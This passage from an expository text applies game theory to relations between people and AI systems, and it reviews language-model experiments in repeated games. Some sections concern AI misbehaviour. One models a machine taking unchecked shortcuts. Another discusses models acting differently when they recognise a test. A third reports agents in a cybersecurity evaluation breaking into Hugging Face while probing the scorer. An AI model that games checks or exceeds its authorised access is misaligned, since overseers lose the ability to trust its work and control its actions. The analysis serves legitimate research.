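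They conclude that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. This depends on their premise that conflict is practically certain without rights. For example, conflict might be certain without rights, with people losing half the time. With rights, conflict might occur in only 20 per cent of cases, but people would lose every time it did because the AI had grown stronger. Rights would then reduce the chance of losing from 50 to 20 per cent. But if the chance of conflict without rights were 30 per cent, people would lose in 15 per cent of cases, and granting rights would raise that to 20 per cent.

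### Hidden strength and hasty commitments

Private information can cause conflict even if nobody's power is changing. Suppose the machine knows whether its chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.7, and people think the two equally likely. Either type of machine would accept an offer of 60, which leaves people with 40. Only the weak type would accept 20. Offering 20 leaves people with 80 if the machine is weak and leads to a conflict worth 20 to them if it is strong, for an average of 50. People therefore make the low offer, and half the time this leads to a conflict that both sides would have avoided if people had known the machine's strength. The machine can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak machine would say the same. Salib and Goldstein oppose a general right to privacy for AIs partly for this reason.

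Clifton points out that AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot, by modifying themselves or letting others inspect how they work. If a machine could prove that it would never demand more than 30 units a year, that would remove the reason to attack it early.

The same ability can be dangerous. When the bargaining range runs from 20 to 40, a machine that commits first to refusing anything below 38 will get 38. People have the same incentive to commit first to offering no more than 22. If both commit before seeing the other's commitment, they fight. Clifton calls this a commitment race and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which each driver gains by visibly throwing away the steering wheel before the other does. Transparency lets each side notice the other's commitment in time to give way, but it also makes committing more worthwhile, because a commitment can influence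 the other side only if they see it.

### Machines that compete to advise one person

People can sometimes gain from conflicts of interest among machines. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines when someone can get good advice from several AI systems even though none of them shares her goals.

In the paper's main example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each company's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Whichever of the two drugs the doctor prescribes, the average payoff is the patient's benefit plus 1.5. Because the added 1.5 is the same for both drugs, the average ranks them as the doctor would.

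The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's own. If U₁ to Uₖ are the advisers' payoffs and u is hers, then for every action she might take and every state of the world,

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

where no weight w is negative and c is a constant. Collina and colleagues describe this as her payoff function lying approximately in the "convex hull" of the advisers' functions.

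The setting is a leader–follower game with several leaders. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its system converses, as it does when it releases a finished model. The user knows these rules, talks to the systems and then chooses the action that looks best to her. Collina and colleagues prove that if one perfectly aligned adviser could have led her to her best action, she does about as well in every Nash equilibrium among the misaligned advisers.

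The condition matters because each adviser could, alone, tell the decision-maker everything she needs. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by doing this, so each adviser's payoff must be at least as high as it would be if she were fully informed. The same must then be true of her own payoff, which is the weighted average of theirs apart from a constant. Suppose drug A gives the patient a benefit of 10 and drug B gives 8. If the doctor is about to prescribe B, company A can raise its payoff from 8 to 13 by showing her the evidence.

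Biases that the advisers share do not cancel out. Suppose both drugs give a benefit of 8 and exercise would give 9, but the doctor doesn't know this and prescribes each drug half the time. Each company then averages 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, but would get only 9 if she recommended exercise, so neither has a reason to mention exercise. Adding more drug companies wouldn't necessarily help. Similarly, if every chatbot developer earns more when people use its product for longer, any weighted average of their payoffs will favour longer use.

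Collina and colleagues prove two other results that also need the weighted-average condition. The first covers a noisily rational user who always reports her current estimates honestly. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser, provided such an adviser could have taught her roughly what each action is worth. The second covers a user who tests every system and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, as an organisation might when choosing a supplier. This result needs no further assumption about how information is distributed.

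They tested the condition by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, first with one prompt that stood in for a person and then with up to 100 rewordings of it that stood in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted combination of the AIs matched the "person" substantially better than any single AI did. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. A combination chosen to fit the data can't do worse on those data than the best single model, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The polls are the more persuasive test because the errors of reworded prompts may cancel more easily than commercial biases do. In separate simulations of the game in which the user picks one adviser, she always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

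None of these experiments tests whether real companies would compete this way. The proofs cover only what one provider could gain by changing its rule alone, so they don't rule out an agreement among providers to withhold information. Companies that advise the same doctors for years could also punish a rival that broke such an agreement.

### Dividing what a group produces

A coalitional game can show how people and machines might divide what they produce together. Suppose a designer alone earns 2, a machine alone earns 0, and the two together earn 10.

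The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. Here, the designer must get at least 2, the machine must get at least 0, and their shares must add up to 10. Any division that gives the designer between 2 and 10 is in the core, so the core does little to narrow down how they might split the 10.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule that gives a single division of a coalition's total payoff. Each player receives the amount it adds when the players join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

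| Order of joining | Designer adds | Machine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, then machine | 2 | 8 |
| Machine, then designer | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

Now add a second machine that can do the same work, so that all three together still earn 10. The designer and the first machine can earn 10 without the second, so any division that gives the second machine something gives those two less than they could earn on their own. The same argument applies to the first machine. The only division in the core therefore gives the designer all 10.

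The Shapley value still gives the machines a positive share. The designer adds 2 if she joins first, which happens in a third of the orders, and 10 if at least one machine is already there. Her share is (2 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7.33, and each machine gets 1.33. With k interchangeable machines, her share is 10 − 8/(k + 1), which approaches 10 as k grows, whereas the core gives her all 10 once there are two machines.

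The core contains the divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. The Shapley value measures average contributions, so it can give a division outside the core. This happens with two machines, because the designer and one machine would have 8.67 between them but could have 10 by dropping the other. The core can also be empty. If each pair of the three neighbours in the earlier example could secure 7 instead of 6, no division of their 9 would satisfy every pair.

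Scarcity can favour the machine instead. If there are two designers and one machine, which can work with only one designer at a time, the three together earn 12. The core then gives each designer 2 and the machine 8.

### What a machine's share could mean

Under current law, a machine's 4 units would go to its owner, so the owner is the real player. In the game with two machines, if one company owns both, the designer can no longer play one against the other, and her share in the core can again be anything from 2 to 10. People gain from having many interchangeable machines only if the machines' owners compete.

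Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let the machine keep its share and spend it on its own goals. A right to trade would also let the machine earn income without the designer. If it could earn 3 by selling its services elsewhere, its Shapley share would rise from 4 to 5.5, and the designer's would fall to 4.5.

The share could also simply measure contribution, with no payment to anyone. An employer might use it to estimate how much of a team's output depends on a program. If the machine's only goal is the designer's payoff, as in an assistance game, there is no conflict over the 10.

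### Coalitions that share control

*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) uses the word "coalition" in another sense. Its hybrid coalition consists of a person and an AI that each propose an action at every step, and a rule decides whose proposal to carry out.

The rule compares how often the person and the AI have chosen each action in the same situation. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If the person takes the first of two routes 90 per cent of the time and the AI takes it 50 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.15. Two thresholds separate agreement, disagreement and a middle range in which the decision depends on context. In Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó's version, the person has the final say and the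 AI learns by moving its frequencies towards the actions carried out. They define equilibrium as the point where the shares of time spent in the three ranges settle down, so neither the person nor the AI has to be making a best response.

A modeller can treat a person and an AI who share control as two players and make the delegation rule part of the game. Some argue that classical game theory can't describe such a partnership, because its preferences may be circular. In one example, the person prefers A to B and B to C, while the AI prefers C to A. If control alternates, the partnership appears to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This shows that the partnership isn't one rational player, but game theory doesn't require it to be.

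The divergence is also a weak guide to who should decide. Two players who each choose the first route half the time have a divergence of 0, even if they disagree on every trip. It also treats a disagreement about a route the same way as one about a dose of medicine. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó present the divergence as an observable stand-in for misalignment and say it doesn't measure welfare.

The framework has no rule for dividing the designer's 10 units. It sets the coalition's payoff at each step to that of the member whose action the rule selects. In the example, C is worth 0.9 to the AI and 0.6 to the person, so when the AI carries out C, the coalition's payoff is 0.9. This leaves out the person's loss from not getting A, which she values at 0.9. To use the core or the Shapley value here, a modeller would first have to state what the person and the AI could each achieve alone, and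 count both of their payoffs whoever was in control.

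## Checking a game model against what people and machines do

A modeller can solve a game correctly and still predict the wrong behaviour, because the payoffs in the table may not be the ones that people and machines act on. Five questions help to find out, and the cheapest come first:

1. Does the predicted equilibrium survive small changes in the payoffs?
2. Are there other equilibria?
3. Do people understand the game?
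4. Does the machine behave as if it had the payoff assigned to it?
5. Does the laboratory result hold in use?

### What each check involves

In the bookkeeper's game, the machine gets 2 for care and 3 for a shortcut that nobody checks. If the unchecked shortcut were really worth 2.5, the equilibrium rate of verification would be 1/7 instead of 1/4, and if it were worth 3.5, the rate would be 1/3. Both sides would still randomise at those values, but at 1.9 care would dominate and the bookkeeper would never need to verify. A modeller who can't say whether the true value is above or below 2 can't yet get a prediction from the model.

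Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged, so it shouldn't change how perfectly rational players behave. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests this on language models playing the prisoner's dilemma, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports in its title that scaling affects cooperation. That is evidence against modeling the players as perfectly rational, but not necessarily against modeling them as noisily rational, because noisily rational players make fewer errors when the stakes are higher.

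When a game has several equilibria, predicting what players will do takes a further argument about which one to expect. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple choose between football and ballet, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Football together is worth 10 to one and 7 to the other, and ballet together is worth the reverse. Both choosing football is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing ballet. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, and they average only 4.1 each. If the game repeats, taking turns is also an equilibrium and averages 8.5 each. Predicting that the couple will reach equilibrium therefore rules out very little.

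In evolutionary models, the result also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an article in which Julian Garcia and Arne Traulsen trace differences between models of cooperation to how each field usually chooses strategies. A modeller can check whether a result depends on this choice by adding strategies that could plausibly invade and solving the model again.

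Researchers can check whether people understand the game by asking them beforehand what each side would earn from every combination of choices. Asking them during play to predict the other side's next move helps separate those who misread the situation from those who understand it but choose differently from the model.

To test the payoff assigned to a machine, the modeller should change something that would alter the choice of a player with that payoff, and see whether the machine's choice changes too. The assigned payoff can be a poor guide to what the machine will do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand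 how the evaluation's scorer worked. A game that gave them a payoff only for completing the set tasks would not have predicted this.

The last check takes the most resources, because it needs the real system and its users. Han and colleagues list how short experiments relate to long-run behaviour as an open question for mixed populations. They suggest calibrating evolutionary models with both experimental and field data.

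### Early language models in two-by-two games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on 144 games with two players and two actions. Each pairing lasted ten rounds, and the prompts labelled the actions F and J. A model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in games in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in "biased" games such as the Battle of the Sexes.

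These scores alone are weak evidence of poor coordination, since two players who alternated perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes would score only 0.85. Better evidence comes from a test that paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched its partner half the time and averaged 5 points instead of a possible 8.5. Changing the labels, the cover story or the currency made no difference.

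Akata and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move. GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, and from the third when it was only watching the game, but it didn't act on these predictions when it played. When the researchers had it predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating but never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It did resume cooperating if the prompt mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes. Its play looks more like a fixed rule, close to grim trigger, than a calculation of points. Defecting against someone who always cooperates earns more points, 10 instead of 8 in this version, but GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another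 round.

The team also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, after telling them that their partner might be a person or a machine. The study compared the ordinary GPT-4 with the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched their partner more often and scored higher with the predicting version. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly with that version, but people's scores did not differ significantly. People were also more likely to take the predicting version for a human.

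Results varied even among models of that period. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly in the repeated Battle of the Sexes, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

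### Tournaments with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the parcel game. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

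The prompt gave the probability that each round would be the last. If that probability is 75 per cent, the chance of another round is 25 per cent, well below the 50 per cent needed for cooperation with these payoffs, so a player who cares only about points should defect.

| Chance that a round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
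| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Both models had instructions to maximise their total score, but only Gemini behaved as if that score were its payoff. In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16 out of 24, and GPT-4o mini died out.

The models gave a reason for every move. In a coded sample from all the tournaments, some of which used older models, about 94 per cent of the Gemini models' reasons and about 76 per cent of the OpenAI models' referred to how long the game might last. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning shaped the decisions. But a stated reason can accompany a choice without causing it, and the analysis of the 75 per cent tournament uses only ten of GPT-4o mini's reasons. The drop in Gemini's cooperation is better evidence that the odds mattered.

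Each tournament ran only once, so chance may explain some of the population changes. The choice of strategies may explain others. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does badly against a player who always defects, grew from 2 players to 6 in a tournament that had no such player.

### Models from 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 25 models and 38 games. Coordination rates were fairly similar across models, from 0.62 to 0.85, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

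The models were told that the cooperation games would last ten rounds. Defecting earns more in the last round, yet people cooperate in it 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Assuming that players maximise points therefore predicts Gemini's last move much better than Claude's. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that they don't reason back from the end of the game. The sample prompt also lists the points without telling the model to maximise them, so the modeller assumed that goal.

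The gap between the extremes is hard to interpret because frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, once per condition, while the smaller models also played one another. The paper also reports 51,906 trials, although its two designs should give about 57,900.

Affonso likens Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, partly because Claude cooperated slightly more often after a defection. But both strategies defect right after a defection and differ only once the partner starts cooperating again. A partner that defects only once, like the one Akata and colleagues used, would be a better test.

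Cooperation also changed greatly between versions. It fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. So a firm that tested one version of its purchasing program would have to test it again after an update.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write whole strategies rather than choose single moves. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then competed in populations of 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies, the standard prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive strategies took over in 2 per cent of runs. This rose to 24 per cent when every action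 had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped by mistake. When 8 of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 12 per cent of runs without mistakes and 60 per cent with them.

A game model that left out mistakes would therefore have badly mispredicted which behaviour lasts. Because the prompts asked for all three kinds of strategy, the experiment measures which ones succeed but shows little about which a prompted model would choose on its own.

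Recent models can coordinate well with copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model that its partner was the same model, then had the pair play once without exchanging messages. A score of 0 means the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, but between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and the Battle of the Sexes.

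Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in games where the players needed to choose different actions. Two copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice, which hurts them in these games but helps in games where they need to match. It is unclear how the two larger models avoided this. The paper describes the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which would let them base their choices on those labels, but its discussion says they had no such labels.

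Coordination was worse in teams. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in the team games, scored 0.13 in the coordination game with two actions and −0.12 with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two larger models out of the team games because of the cost. They also didn't test a partner who takes turns, so it's unclear whether GPT-4's particular failure persists in newer models.

### Games the model has seen before

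Books and papers about the prisoner's dilemma are common in training data, so a language model may repeat a familiar answer without working it out. To detect this, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses four versions of each game: the standard version, one with a different story and labels, one that also changes the numbers, and one in which the usual human answer no longer earns the most.

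In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A model that follows the payoffs should refuse an offer of 30, while one that follows the familiar pattern may accept it. A model playing both roles might never make such an offer, so the researchers also presented nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points, in twenty games each.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that an uncertain ending makes memorised answers less useful. But textbooks also explain that cooperation needs a long enough future, so Gemini could have applied that memorised rule. Its play would then still be predictable in a prisoner's dilemma, but perhaps not in an unfamiliar game with the same incentives.

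### Wording and labels

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the prompt one step at a time. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger of its four models cooperated nearly all the time, whatever the payoffs. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four played an erratic mixture of the two. One model's cooperation rose from 2 to 100 per cent when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task, so its defection had depended on recognising the game.

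A modeller can detect such effects by changing one feature at a time while keeping the payoffs fixed. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the description of the player, the wording of the instructions and the record of earlier rounds in this way. Affonso randomised the labels and their order, which prevents one label from dominating the average but can hide how much a single prompt matters. Akata and colleagues excluded several small models that chose whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time.

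Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models for moves labelled C or D, and those labels may have raised cooperation overall. They can't explain why Gemini stopped cooperating at 75 per cent, because they were the same in every tournament.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can check for this by presenting the same decision in an obvious experiment and in realistic work. They could give the bookkeeper's machine the choice between care and a shortcut once as a table of points and once in a batch of invoices with known totals. If it takes more shortcuts with the invoices, the table overstates how careful it will be at work.

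The two versions must have the same payoffs. Otherwise, a difference in behaviour could come from the incentives rather than from awareness of the test. Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for references to an experiment. A reference shows that the model recognised the test, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, models sometimes named the prisoner's dilemma when giving reasons for their moves. This shows that they recognised the game, but not that recognising it changed what they did.

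### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers hope to use language models instead. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* describes this hope but notes that the behavioural sciences will still need human participants in the end.

The obvious test is to run the same experiment with people and machines. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, several language models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time when partners kept changing, compared with 28.5 per cent for people. The models were small and some were old, so newer ones might match people more closely.

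A model used to predict the effect of a new rule has to respond to changes as people do, so matching an average wouldn't be enough. Here, it should also cooperate less when partners keep changing. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that language models performed about as well as the best of 240 classic strategies but adapted to changes less well than people. Han and colleagues also warn that similar behaviour need not come from similar thinking. The safest check is to have the model predict the results of an experiment for which nobody has published results, then run that experiment with people.

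### A test that could refute the trust-or-verify model

The bookkeeper's game makes an unusual prediction. If the machine's payoff for a caught shortcut falls from −1 to −5, people should verify half as often and the machine should take just as many shortcuts. Other assumptions about the two players give different results:

| Assumption | Verification, before and after | Shortcuts, before and after |
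|---|---|---|
| Both choose without seeing the other's choice, and make no errors | 25%, 12.5% | 16.7%, 16.7% |
| The same, but the person is noisily rational (λ = 2) | 25%, 12.5% | 7.5%, 0.5% |
| The person commits to a rate first | Just over 25%, just over 12.5% | 0%, 0% |
| The person verifies 20% of totals out of habit | 20%, 20% | 100%, 0% |
| The machine always takes shortcuts on 10% of totals | 0%, 0% | 10%, 10% |

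The results would support the original model only if verification fell while the rate of shortcuts stayed the same, because a machine that ignored the penalty would also leave the rate of shortcuts unchanged.

The researcher should first test the machine alone, against a program that verifies a fixed share of totals, and give it time to adapt through training or repeated play. The machine should switch from taking shortcuts to working carefully when that share passes 25 per cent with the smaller penalty, or 12.5 per cent with the larger one. If it switches at a different share, or never switches, the payoffs in the table are wrong, and the researcher should correct them before involving people.

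People who can correctly state the payoffs then play many rounds under one penalty or the other. They should meet a different copy of the machine each time, so that neither side can build a reputation. About 150 totals under each penalty would usually be enough to detect the fall in verification. Measuring the change in shortcuts takes more data, because the researcher has to distinguish no change from a small one. With 150 totals per penalty, the margin of error on that change is about 8 percentage points, too wide to rule out the 7-point fall that the noisily rational model predicts. With 600 per penalty, the margin is about 4 points. One person's choices are not independent of each other, so the study would need more totals than these figures suggest.

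A second experiment could halve the effort of verifying. Here the original model predicts the opposite pattern, with shortcuts falling from 16.7 to 8.3 per cent and verification staying at 25 per cent. The model would be wrong about what drives each side if the penalty mainly reduced shortcuts, or if easier checks mainly increased verification. The laboratory results that Agarwal and colleagues cite already make the noisily rational version a serious alternative.

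In a working office, the same test requires someone other than the bookkeeper to recheck a random sample of the totals she trusted, to measure the true rate of shortcuts. If the researcher counted only the shortcuts she caught, the original model would predict a fall from 4.2 to 2.1 per cent of totals only because she checks half as often, and the penalty would appear to have worked.
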